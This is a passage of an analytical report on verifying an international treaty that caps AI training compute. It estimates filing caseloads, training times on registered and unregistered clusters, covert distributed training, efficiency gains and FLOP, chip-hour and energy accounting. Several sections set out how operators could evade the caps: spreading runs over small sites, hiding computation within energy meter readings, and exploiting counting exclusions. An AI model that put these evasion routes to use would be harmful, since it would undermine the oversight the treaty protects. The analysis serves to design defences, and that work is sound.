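Scher and colleagues admit that verification risks leaking sensitive information. Access logs and the ban on removing data would not stop a rival country's inspectors from remembering the code they had read. The international body can also obtain the finished model. The book version forbids the body to share information about a declared run unless it finds a violation. The 2025 draft gives that information to the United States and China, which makes concealment harder and leaks more likely. The whitelist might reduce the damage, because a run limited to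 approved methods should contain fewer secret ones, but it would not protect a company whose advantage lay in its data.

### How many runs there would be to review

Belfield expects such rules to impose little burden, because only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, and they do so once or twice a year. That argument concerns runs above about 10²⁶ FLOP. MIRI's monitored threshold is ten thousand times lower, and far more organisations train models at that scale.

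No one publishes a count of training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but counts of models allow a rough estimate. At the end of March 2024, Rahman and colleagues had confirmed 81 models above 10²³ FLOP and had another 86 that might qualify. Epoch AI counted at least 324 in May 2025, and by March 2026 its file of such models had 491 entries, according to Malik. These figures imply 135 to 200 additions a year, some of them older models that Epoch AI found late. If 50 to 100 of the 324 were above the cap, as Scher and colleagues' count for mid-2025 suggests, roughly 70–85% were below it. Applying that share to the yearly additions gives about 90 to 170 models a year between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP.

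The number of models between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP can be estimated from how developers divided their training compute among models of different sizes. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) found that models ten times as large received, as a group, between 8 and 12.6 times as much compute. Each of these larger models also needed ten times as much, so there must have been about as many models in one tenfold range as in the next. Doubling the earlier figure for 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP gives 180 to 340 published models a year between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

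This probably underestimates the number of filings. Epoch AI can count only models that their developers have made public, and it does not count post-training separately, so DeepSeek-V3 and the R1 model built from it appear as one. Under the 2025 draft, each post-training run above 10²² FLOP would need its own approval, as would large experiments that never led to a product. Kumar and Manning warn that their data also miss many models far below the frontier. Some models may also belong on the other side of a threshold, because Epoch AI considers its "confident" compute estimates accurate only to within a factor of three and its "speculative" ones only to within a factor of thirty.

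The table shows what the caseload would be if each published model corresponded to one, three or ten filings. These multipliers are guesses, and so is the assumption that each review takes forty working days of staff time.

| Filings per published model | Filings a year | Open at once, if each takes thirty days | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180–340 | 15–28 | 33–62 |
| 3 | 540–1,020 | 44–84 | 98–185 |
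| 10 | 1,800–3,400 | 150–280 | 330–620 |

A treaty would change these numbers. Companies that now train above the cap might move to runs just below it, while others might give up small projects to avoid the paperwork. The ban on new methods could also give developers fewer reasons to train new models.

Even the top row would be substantial work for an agency in its first year, and the two-inspector rule would also require officials from two countries to visit a site for every filing. Kumar and Manning warn that governments that underestimate the number of models may not build enough capacity to apply their own rules. Under the book version, an overloaded agency would have to let unread filings through after thirty days or routinely issue extensions. Under the 2025 draft, the filings would wait until the agency could review them, which would delay developers.

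The body could shorten the queue by granting a presumption of approval for safe activities such as medical technology, which both versions allow it to do. A broader remedy would be to require only advance notice for runs between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP and keep prior approval for larger ones. On the estimate above, this would roughly halve the number of approvals, and Tarnfield's new model would still need one.

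## Calculations of what declared capacity alone can limit

The number and type of chips in a registry entry are enough to calculate how fast a cluster could train a model if its owner used it for nothing else. Scher and colleagues make this calculation for 16 H100s, the largest set that could stay off the register under their draft. They assume 50% utilisation and the 8-bit number format FP8, in which an H100 has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. They call these figures "realistic but optimistic".

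**16 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s**

At this speed the cluster would reach the monitored threshold of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in two years.

The table applies the same assumptions to larger clusters. Under these assumptions, each chip does 2.5 times as much computation in a given time as it would with 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, so the times are close to the shortest an operator could realistically achieve. The last column covers 90 days, the longest a state may wait between filings to the register.

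| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | None (12% of one) |
| 2,000 (Tarnfield) | 84 minutes | 5.8 days | 15 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 77 |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | 770 |
| 300,000 | 34 seconds | 56 minutes | 2,300 |

The largest data centres had about 300,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

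The owner of the 100,000-chip cluster could use the 90 days for one run of 7.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 770 separate runs. That is 770 times the cap, and nearly twelve times what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-5. The state's filings before and after the run would be identical, and both would be accurate. More frequent filings would not reveal the run, because the chips stay the same whatever they are used for. Even a cluster of about 130 H100s could complete a run at the cap between one filing and the next.

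In August 2026 the open-source project Marin began training a language model in public. The project planned to train it for about three months on 18 trillion tokens (Hall, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, 2026). The model uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token, so the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives a total of 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Huxiu, a Chinese technology site, reports a similar total of 2.7 × 10²⁴ and describes the hardware as eleven Nvidia GB200 NVL72 systems (*斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程*, 2026). Each system contains 72 chips, and together the eleven systems have the capacity of about 1,800 H100s, slightly less than Tarnfield owns.

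On the assumptions in the table, Marin's run would take two and a half weeks. The plan is for three months, which implies that the chips would achieve only about a fifth of their 16-bit peak speed. Declared capacity therefore gives a minimum time for a run, and a real run can take several times longer. Even so, the planned run would use almost three times the compute allowed by the cap, on a cluster that is not exceptionally large.

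Registration alone therefore keeps unregistered clusters so small that a large training run on one would take years. A large registered cluster could exceed the cap in days or hours, and only control over how its owner uses it can prevent that.

### Cases in which capacity does set a limit

Capacity becomes a limit if the chips are off, because the speed in the calculation is then zero. Inspectors need to check only that the chips have no power, which is much easier than checking what kind of work they are doing. The 2025 draft already requires a shutdown where monitoring falls short. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes shutdown as a last resort that would also end the economic benefits of inference.

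A treaty could also cap the total number of chips. Article VI of the 2025 draft lets the Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world produces each year. Manufacturers could replace ageing chips and add some for approved uses, but no state could stockpile enough chips to develop superintelligence soon after leaving the treaty.

Such a ceiling could not enforce the cap, because too many chips already exist. Epoch AI put the stock at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If all of them could work on one model, they would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about a minute. For the number of chips alone to prevent a run from reaching the cap within a year, the ceiling would have to be 32 H100s for the whole world. A production limit does affect much larger runs and how much warning other states would get. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that scrapping existing chips and the factories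 that make them would give far more warning, since a state might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing models.

States could also keep every cluster small. If they divided the 2025 stock of chips into sets of 16, no single set could reach the cap in less than two years, but inspectors would have nearly a million sites to watch. The draft instead gathers chips into a few large facilities that inspectors can reach. This makes the chips easier to count and switch off, but puts enough of them in one place to break the cap quickly. Consolidation therefore makes sense only if inspectors can check or restrict what the chips do, for example by slowing the connections between them.

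### How long an unregistered operator would wait

Two years is a long training run by present standards, but under a treaty it might not be too long. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses an earlier model from Epoch AI to estimate the longest run worth starting. While chips, methods and budgets are improving quickly, a developer who starts a very long run will be overtaken by one who starts later with better resources. The limit is

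**longest run = 1 ÷ (growth of chip efficiency + growth of training efficiency + growth of spending)**

with each growth rate expressed as a continuous annual rate. At the rates of recent years, the answer is about four and a half months. In that time, 16 H100s would perform 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth of the cap. Rahman then assumes that a treaty slows the annual improvement in chips to 6%, in training methods to 50% and in spending to 3%. The longest worthwhile run becomes 740 days, in which 16 H100s would perform 1.01 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

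The registration limit therefore leaves almost no margin for enforcing the cap. If the treaty slowed AI progress, it would also remove the main commercial reason to avoid two-year runs. But a longer run is more likely to be discovered, because informants and investigators have more time to expose it.

### Training spread over many small sites

The two-year figure also assumes that the operator has only one small cluster. In distributed training, several sites work on the same model and exchange results over the internet. The 2025 draft already treats such sites as one cluster that must be registered, but finding them is difficult.

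Rahman simulated spreading a training run across sites with no more than 16 H100-equivalents each, linked by ordinary internet connections. An operator could exceed the draft's cap with hardware costing about $1.6 million. The hardware cost rose to $31 million for 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and to $3.8 billion for 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law. At 10²⁵ FLOP, spreading out the work cost about three times as much as training in one place. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the resulting model would be only as good as one from an efficient run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

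These are extrapolations, and they are much better supported for the treaty's cap than for the higher thresholds. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies training in parallel. The largest published run using this family of methods, Covenant-72B, took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The cap is about twice that, and 10²⁶ FLOP is about 200 times that. The simulation also gives the operator some advantages, such as an unlimited supply of good training data.

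At the end of 2025, the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest conventional ones. Their compute was growing about twentyfold a year, against fivefold at the frontier, but Epoch AI doubted that such projects could gather enough chips to catch up this decade. The draft treaty's cap, however, is far below the frontier. The largest internet-trained model on Epoch AI's list had used 6 × 10²³ FLOP, more than half of what the draft would allow.

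Large companies are also developing these methods, partly to make better use of chips in different places. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a test of one such method, Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google researchers helped develop. A 12-billion-parameter model trained across four regions of the United States performed as well on standard benchmarks as one trained in a single data centre. The links between regions ran at 2–5 gigabits per second, far below the speed at which the draft counts connected chips as one cluster, so a test of connection speed alone could miss such an arrangement.

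Some critics conclude that this approach will work only for a limited time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports Mueller's argument that AI compute is "just distributed computing", which governments could control only by controlling all computing infrastructure. The paper warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, governments could lose the ability to physically detect the largest runs within a decade.

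### Finding the sites

Rahman rated six countermeasures by how well they would work against private groups and against states, and by the burden they would place on everyone else.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Limit on memory in unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
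| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

The ratings are one researcher's judgement, based on fairly concrete reasons. A covert network needs more chips than a single cluster, so a registry that tracks chips from owner to owner gives more chances to detect missing chips. The network also needs people to install and maintain equipment at every site, and any of them might report it. Automatic location checks would help most, but today's chips do not have them, and owners could not add them to many chips already in use. Rahman recommends against the last two measures in the table.

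The memory limit would close a gap in the draft, which defines a registrable cluster only by its speed. A site with more memory can hold a larger model, which reduces the waste in distributed training. Rahman would therefore also require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Rahman estimates that this would raise the cost of a covert run of 10²⁵ FLOP by about half. It would also require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, which would give investigators more to find.

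Researchers disagree about whether electricity use would reveal sites this small. Rahman assumes it would not. Six months later, Parshall (2026) analyzed electrical load across the national grid in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* and reached a more hopeful conclusion. Even 16 H100-equivalents draw about twenty times as much power on average as a typical household, so they could not run on a residential meter. Investigators could therefore search only commercial and industrial customers, where a cluster with its own meter would stand out because its load is high around the clock. Parshall also considers clusters that share a meter with a larger business.

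Power data can narrow the search, but somebody must still visit the suspicious addresses. In many of Parshall's scenarios, the number of visits is of the same order as the roughly 30,000 inspections a year by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. A large country could carry out that many, but the treaty's own inspectors could not, since the 2025 draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one state. Each national government would therefore have to do the searching, which works well if it wants to find the sites. If the government is running them itself, other states would have to rely on their intelligence services and a few inspections.

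### How better training methods erode fixed limits

All these calculations assume that 10²⁴ FLOP will always train an equally capable model, but better training methods keep increasing the capability that this much compute can produce. The threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues assume comes from Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 compared 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that, every 8.4 months, developers came to need only half as much pre-training compute to reach the same performance, which is a 2.7-fold improvement a year. The halving time could plausibly be as short as 4.5 months or as long as 14.3 (a 95% confidence interval). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the range as roughly two- to sixfold a year.

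Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the improvement at about sixfold a year, with estimates ranging from no improvement to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly developers cut the compute needed to match capabilities that others had already reached. It puts that rate at 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, including post-training. For the following year, MIRI expected about twentyfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the 2024 study's lead author also raises the earlier figure, to a best guess of tenfold a year with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

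The next table shows how these rates would affect the draft's limits if they continued. The first row uses Rahman's assumption of 50% a year under a treaty that restricts research. The last column uses 10²⁶ FLOP as the scale of today's largest runs. The *International AI Safety Report* says these runs have probably passed that figure.

| Yearly improvement | Compute that would do the work of 10²⁴ FLOP after two years | H100s that would do the work of 16 after two years | Time until a run at the cap matches one of 10²⁶ FLOP today |
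|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (Rahman, under a treaty) | 4.4 × 10²³ | 7 | 11 years |
| 3× (Ho and colleagues, rounded) | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 | 4.2 years |
| 6× (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 2.8 × 10²² | 0.4 | 2.6 years |
| 10× (Epoch AI) | 1.0 × 10²² | 0.16 | 2 years |
| 20× (MIRI) | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 0.04 | 1.5 years |

According to Barnett, as training methods improve, developers could train more capable models on registered clusters without exceeding the cap, so the international body would have to lower it. Unregistered clusters, which nobody monitors, could also produce capabilities that once needed a data centre. The body can lower the cap if its members agree. Unregistered clusters are harder to deal with, because lowering the registration limit would bring in many more owners and make the search for violations more intrusive. If training methods kept improving for long enough, a single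 consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model, and Barnett thinks that limits based on compute would then probably be unworkable.

The faster estimates may not apply under a treaty, however. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes: the switch to transformers from an older design, the LSTM, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more as training runs get larger. In small experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If efficiency has improved mainly because developers kept scaling up, a cap that stops them from scaling would also slow the efficiency gains that weaken it. But the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the conclusion depends on extending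 their trends to runs 100,000 times larger.

Epoch AI suggests that better training data, including data from stronger models, explains much of the rest. In one early case, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took 3% of the compute. A cap would not prevent this kind of improvement, since developers could train new models to imitate the strong ones that people have already downloaded. The draft's whitelist would cover such methods, but only in runs above 10²² FLOP.

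The research ban accounts for most of the difference between the first row of the table and the others. Barnett expects a ban to be hard to verify, and much less effective if AI systems can do the research themselves. Without a ban, lowering the registration limit would help only briefly. Scher and colleagues mention that the body might need to lower it from 16 H100-equivalents to 8, which would make up for less than eight months of progress at threefold a year, and less than four months at tenfold.

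## FLOP, chip-hours or energy as the unit of reporting

A treaty that controls how operators use their chips needs a unit for reporting that use. The drafts set their caps in FLOP. Operators have to calculate the FLOP of a training run, either from the design of the model or from the time their chips spent on the job, because no instrument in a data centre displays it. Operators could also report chip-hours, which their scheduling software records, or energy, which a meter on the power supply measures.

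Tarnfield's planned run comes out as follows.

| Unit | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP, from the model | 6 × 20 billion parameters × 4.3 trillion tokens | 5.2 × 10²³ |
| FLOP, from the hardware | 500 chips × 990 trillion FLOP/s × 40% × thirty days | 5.1 × 10²³ |
| Chip-hours | 500 chips × 720 hours | 360,000 |
| Energy | 360,000 chip-hours × 0.7 kilowatts | 252 megawatt-hours |

The energy figure assumes that every chip constantly draws 700 watts, the H100's rated maximum. It leaves out cooling and the rest of the server.

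### Two ways to estimate FLOP

The six in the first calculation is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token in training. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Marin's model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so an inspector who entered all 535 billion would overstate the compute 23-fold.

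The formula also leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with others in the same passage. This step takes more compute per token as passages get longer. For a model of Tarnfield's size and ordinary proportions, attention adds roughly 5–11% to the total with 8,000-token passages and at least doubles it with 150,000-token passages. The European Commission limits the formula to models that are large relative to their passages, to keep the omission negligible. But its test compares passage length with the number of parameters, so a model with 20 billion parameters would pass even with passages of a billion tokens.

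The hardware calculation works for any design, but the answer depends on utilisation. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, an image model took 200,000 hours on A100 chips. At an assumed peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP/s and 50% utilisation, the total is about 10²³ FLOP. At 30% utilisation, it would be 6.5 × 10²². The difference matters in EU law because the Commission uses 10²³ FLOP as its main sign that a model is general-purpose. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave that as the threshold in July 2026, and the Commission's page lists no version of the guidelines after July 2025.

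Even with perfect information, the two methods can count different things. To save memory, developers often have chips discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. Repeating all of the first pass through the model raises the work from six operations per parameter per token to eight. Tarnfield's chips would then perform 6.9 × 10²³ operations, although the formula still gives 5.2 × 10²³. The Commission excludes this recomputation, while Scher and colleagues define FLOP by the number of mathematical operations done, which seems to include it. A reporting form would therefore have to specify whether utilisation means useful operations (40% in this case) or all operations (53%).

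### Number formats

A shorter number format lets a chip perform more operations per second, but training a given model on a given text takes about the same number of operations. If Tarnfield switched to 8-bit numbers and kept its utilisation at 40%, it would finish the planned model in fifteen days instead of thirty. A rule that converted all operations to 16-bit equivalents would halve its reported total. The draft by Scher and colleagues prevents this by using the higher of the equivalent and actual totals. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its format.

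| Format | Actual operations | 16-bit equivalent | Total under Scher and colleagues' draft | Total under the Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 5.2 × 10²³ | 2.6 × 10²³ | 5.2 × 10²³ | 5.2 × 10²³ |
| 16-bit | 5.2 × 10²³ | 5.2 × 10²³ | 5.2 × 10²³ | 5.2 × 10²³ |
| 32-bit | 5.2 × 10²³ | 1.03 × 10²⁴ | 1.03 × 10²⁴ (above the cap) | 5.2 × 10²³ |

The table weights each operation by the length of its numbers. The draft uses this method to rate chips but gives no rule for converting the operations in a training run, so inspectors could convert them either by length or by the chip's speed in each format. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists an A100's peak speed as 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 19.5 trillion with standard 32-bit numbers. Each 32-bit operation would therefore count as sixteen 16-bit operations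 if converted by speed, but as two if converted by length. A run of 10²³ 32-bit operations would total 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by speed, which breaks the cap, but only 2 × 10²³ by length. Few developers would choose to train a large model so slowly, but the two inspectors at a site need to use the same rule.

### Work outside the final run

Developers also use compute on work that the final model's parameter and token counts do not reflect. Suppose a fault on day twenty destroys two days of Tarnfield's training and the company repeats them. The lost work took 24,000 chip-hours and about 3.4 × 10²² FLOP, more than three times the monitored threshold. The model formula gives the same total, because the finished model has learned from the same text. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the repeated operations seem to count. The Commission's general rule is to include compute that contributes to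 the model's capabilities, which would seem to exclude the lost days.

Synthetic data is text that another model writes for use in training. If Tarnfield had a dense model of 100 billion parameters write a trillion tokens, this would take about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. The company might keep only the best tenth, which would be about 2% of its training text. The Commission counts the compute for all of the generated text, including the discarded nine-tenths, unless the text is publicly accessible. The draft by Scher and colleagues seems to count none of this compute, because writing text does not change any parameters.

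In reinforcement learning, a model produces trial answers, called rollouts, and the developer trains it on some of them. Suppose Tarnfield's new model writes 500 billion tokens of rollouts and is trained on a tenth of them. The training steps take 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the monitored threshold, but the rollouts take another 2 × 10²², so the job needs approval only if rollouts count. The draft's definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning but doesn't mention rollouts. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies record them as inference.

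The Commission defines training compute in two ways. It counts only compute that directly contributes to changing the parameters when deciding whether a model is general-purpose. It uses a broader, cumulative count for the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the last column below shows that count.

| Tarnfield's work | Operations | Scher and colleagues' draft | Commission's cumulative count |
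|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, by the formula | 5.2 × 10²³ | Counts | Counts |
| Recomputation | 1.7 × 10²³ | Seems to count | Does not count |
| Two repeated days | 3.4 × 10²² | Seems to count | Seems not to count |
| Writing synthetic text | 2 × 10²³ | Seems not to count | Counts unless the text is public |
| Reinforcement learning: training steps | 6 × 10²¹ | Counts as a separate run | Counts |
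| Reinforcement learning: rollouts | 2 × 10²² | Unclear | Seems to count |

Both methods give a total of a little over 7 × 10²³ FLOP, but the agreement is a coincidence. If Tarnfield published its synthetic text, the Commission's figure would fall by more than a quarter with no change to the model.

The Commission also excludes tests of a finished model, exploratory research, and the training of reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. If a new model learns to imitate a larger one, the compute used to train the larger one does not count either. This last exclusion keeps the accounting manageable, but under a cap it would let a developer benefit from a very large earlier run without reporting it.

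In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) prefer to count all compute that directly contributes to parameter updates unless a specific exclusion applies. They warn that synthetic data, reasoning models and self-play, in which a model learns from its own attempts, are weakening the link between pre-training compute and capability. They found that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had published detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. Rule-makers were therefore deciding what to count with little evidence of how much compute each activity uses.

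### Fine-tuning under the Commission's rules

The Commission treats fine-tuning differently depending on who does it. If Tarnfield fine-tunes its own model, even after releasing it, the work counts as part of that model's lifecycle, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains. If Tarnfield fine-tunes another company's model, it generally becomes the provider of a new model only when it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, that threshold would be about 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the post-training cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

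A company that modifies someone else's model may not know how much compute the original took. If the model has systemic risk, the company can use a third of 10²⁵ FLOP as the limit instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the one-third limit, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

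The one-third rule determines which company has legal duties for a model, but it would work badly as a limit on compute. Several companies could each add slightly less than a third to the same model without any of them becoming the provider of a new one. A treaty that counted compute cumulatively would need to carry the total forward from one company to the next.

### Chip-hours and mixed chips

Chip-hours avoid most of these problems of definition. Failed runs, rollouts and recomputation all occupy chips, so they appear in the total. Dean and Larsen propose that AI companies log their work in GPU-hours (GPUs are the most common kind of AI chip), with the chip type and time window for each entry. They also propose estimating idle compute, which includes spare chips, downtime and racks not yet in service. An inspector could then compare the total, including idle time, with the number of chips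 on the register.

A chip-hour figure is of little use unless the report specifies the chip. If Tarnfield used 250 H100s and 250 A100s for thirty days, it would record the same 360,000 chip-hours as before. But an A100 has 0.315 times the 16-bit speed of an H100, so the total would be about 237,000 H100-equivalent hours. The Commission's hardware method makes the same adjustment by averaging the chips' peak speeds, weighted by the number of each type.

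No single ratio is right for every job. Some developers train in an 8-bit floating-point format that the H100 supports but the A100 does not. For a job in that format, an A100 using 16-bit numbers would be worth only 0.16 of an H100. Ratings by speed also ignore differences in memory, which can matter more than arithmetic when a model is generating text. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that memory matters, but they rate chips by operations per second because they consider it the most relevant measure. Dean and Larsen want companies to disclose the ratios they use. A treaty body could go further and publish one official table, which would stop operators from choosing ratios that suited them.

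Chip-hours measure how long chips were busy and not what they were doing, but they can be converted into an upper limit on FLOP. At full speed with 8-bit numbers, an H100 would need about 140,000 hours to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a job that uses fewer H100-hours than that cannot exceed the cap in that format. Tarnfield's 360,000 hours could yield up to 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, five times what the company plans.

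### What an energy meter can bound

Every operation uses some energy, so the total energy limits how much work the chips can have done. A meter on the power feed has the further advantage that its readings do not pass through chips or software that the operator controls. Kimpson and colleagues worked out how much hidden computation could still fit within an unsuspicious reading. They treat the total as the sum of three parts:

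**energy = energy of declared work + energy of hidden work + overhead**

An inspector sees only the total energy use, which includes overhead, the power a chip draws whether or not it is calculating, such as for leakage and cooling. The energy used by declared work is also uncertain, because the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data, the distance the data travels within the chip, and the voltage. In tests on an A100, it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Most of that 25-fold range came from the number format. Different data changed the energy per operation by a factor of 1.9, and different memory locations changed it by only 4%. The researchers could not vary the voltage, so they estimated its effect at about a factor of 1.5.

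Even if an inspector knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, its cost could be anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. An honest operator might be at the top of this range, so the inspector has to accept a reading that high. If the declared work actually cost less, the difference could have powered hidden work. Uncertainty about the overhead adds a further 41 watts per chip. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, which gives two limits:

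**hidden work ≤ the smaller of (spare energy ÷ energy per hidden operation) and (free time × speed of hidden work)**

Kimpson and colleagues measure hidden work in machines, where one machine is the work a chip could do in the period at its peak speed in the declared format. If *h* is the share of that capacity used by the declared work, their A100 measurements give an energy limit on hidden work of about 2.14*h* + 0.26 and a time limit of 2(1 − *h*). As *h* rises, the energy limit rises because the declared work accounts for more energy in which other work could be hidden, while the time limit falls because less time is left. The two limits meet when *h* is 0.42, where hidden work reaches its maximum of 1.16 machines. This can exceed one because the hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work.

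This bound is deliberately pessimistic because it takes the worst value of every uncertain quantity at once. To test how much work could actually be hidden, the researchers ran pairs of jobs that used equal energy, one with hidden work and one without. The hidden work reached 0.41 machines. The true worst case for an inspector who has only a meter and knows the declared format is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16 machines.

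Re-running a sample of the declared work tightens the bound. Inspectors measure how much energy that work uses on their own chips, so they needn't allow for the whole range from 1.10 to 2.19. They still have to allow for differences between their chips and the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues assume a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation, which lowers the bound to 0.34 machines. The assumption seems reasonable for chips of the same model, because four A100s agreed to within 2–3%. With a difference of 0.2 picojoules, which the paper uses for chips from different makers, the bound would be about 0.54 machines.

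That improvement requires inspectors to know the clock speed at which the operator's chips ran, because changing the clock speed changes the voltage and therefore the energy per operation. Without the clock speed, the bound stays at about one machine even with re-running. An antenna beside the rack might be able to measure it, but no method is ready for use.

The next table scales the results to all 2,000 of Tarnfield's chips for thirty days, a capacity of 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each row keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

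| What inspectors know or assume | Limit on hidden work, in machines | Equivalent for Tarnfield |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy and the format of the declared work | 1.16 | 6.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Re-running, with the clock speed and memory use known | 0.34 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy per operation as two language-model workloads that the researchers tested | 0.071 | 3.6 × 10²³ |
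| Chips stay in a working state, so their overhead is never that of a cold chip | 0.059 | 3.0 × 10²³ |

The scaling is only illustrative. Kimpson and colleagues tested A100s one at a time, using the chips' built-in energy sensors, and they leave open how to extend the bound to a whole facility. They also assume that the declared work ran. Subject to those reservations, metering without re-running the declared work could miss hidden work amounting to several times the compute the cap allows. Even in the last row, hidden work could reach thirty times the monitored threshold in a month.

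The third row makes the largest difference to a treaty because it brings Tarnfield's monthly figure below the cap, but it depends on an assumption about what the operator is hiding. The least demanding hidden operations in the tests were multiplications by zero, which produce nothing of value. The two language-model workloads were at least five times as demanding per operation, but Kimpson and colleagues do not claim that this holds for all useful work. Assuming instead that hidden training must use 16-bit numbers gives 0.66 machines without re-running and 0.23 with it. This assumption is easier to defend for pre-training, because the researchers do not consider 8-bit integers a viable way to pre-train a frontier model.

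Changes in power readings over time may also help show what kind of work ran. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) studies that separate question using simulated data centres.

### Choosing a unit and checking it

| | FLOP | H100-equivalent hours | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of measurement | Operator must calculate it, and methods can differ by a third or more | Scheduling software records it | Meter measures it, but for everything on the same feed |
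| Resistance to misreporting | Low without evidence about the model, data and utilisation | Total is checkable against the register, purpose is not | Trusted meter is hard to falsify, but its reading leaves room for hidden work |
| Fit with a cap on each run | Direct | Gives a ceiling | Poor, because one reading can cover many jobs |
| Stability as chips improve | Good | Needs new conversion ratios | Poor, because each operation takes less energy |

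Newer chips use much less energy per operation. At their rated power and peak 16-bit speed, an A100 uses about 1.3 picojoules per operation and an H100 about 0.7, so a limit in megawatt-hours would have allowed 1.8 times as much computation after one generation of chips. A FLOP limit does not loosen as chips improve, although better training methods still change what a given number of FLOP can achieve. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reports that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update its 2023 compute threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

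FLOP is the natural unit for the legal limit because it is the only one of the three that describes a single run directly. Chip-hours and energy are more useful as checks. Erben and colleagues list agreement between different measures of compute as one way to verify a declaration. If Tarnfield reported 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP and 360,000 H100-hours, an inspector could calculate a utilisation of 40% from the two figures, which is normal. If it reported the same FLOP but only 240,000 hours, utilisation would have to be 60%, higher than any of the 61 figures in Malik's list. The register would also show 120,000 chip-hours unaccounted for.

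Understated FLOP is harder to catch. If Tarnfield had reported half the true total, its utilisation would have appeared to be 20%, which is poor but within the range that honest developers achieve. A report of 10²³ FLOP would have implied 8%, which would be hard to explain. The check is therefore good at exposing large errors but can easily miss moderate ones.

A cap also needs a rule about uncertainty. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If a treaty used the same rule, an operator could honestly report 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP for a run that reached the cap. The treaty could require operators to report the highest plausible total as well as their best estimate, with compliance judged by the higher figure.

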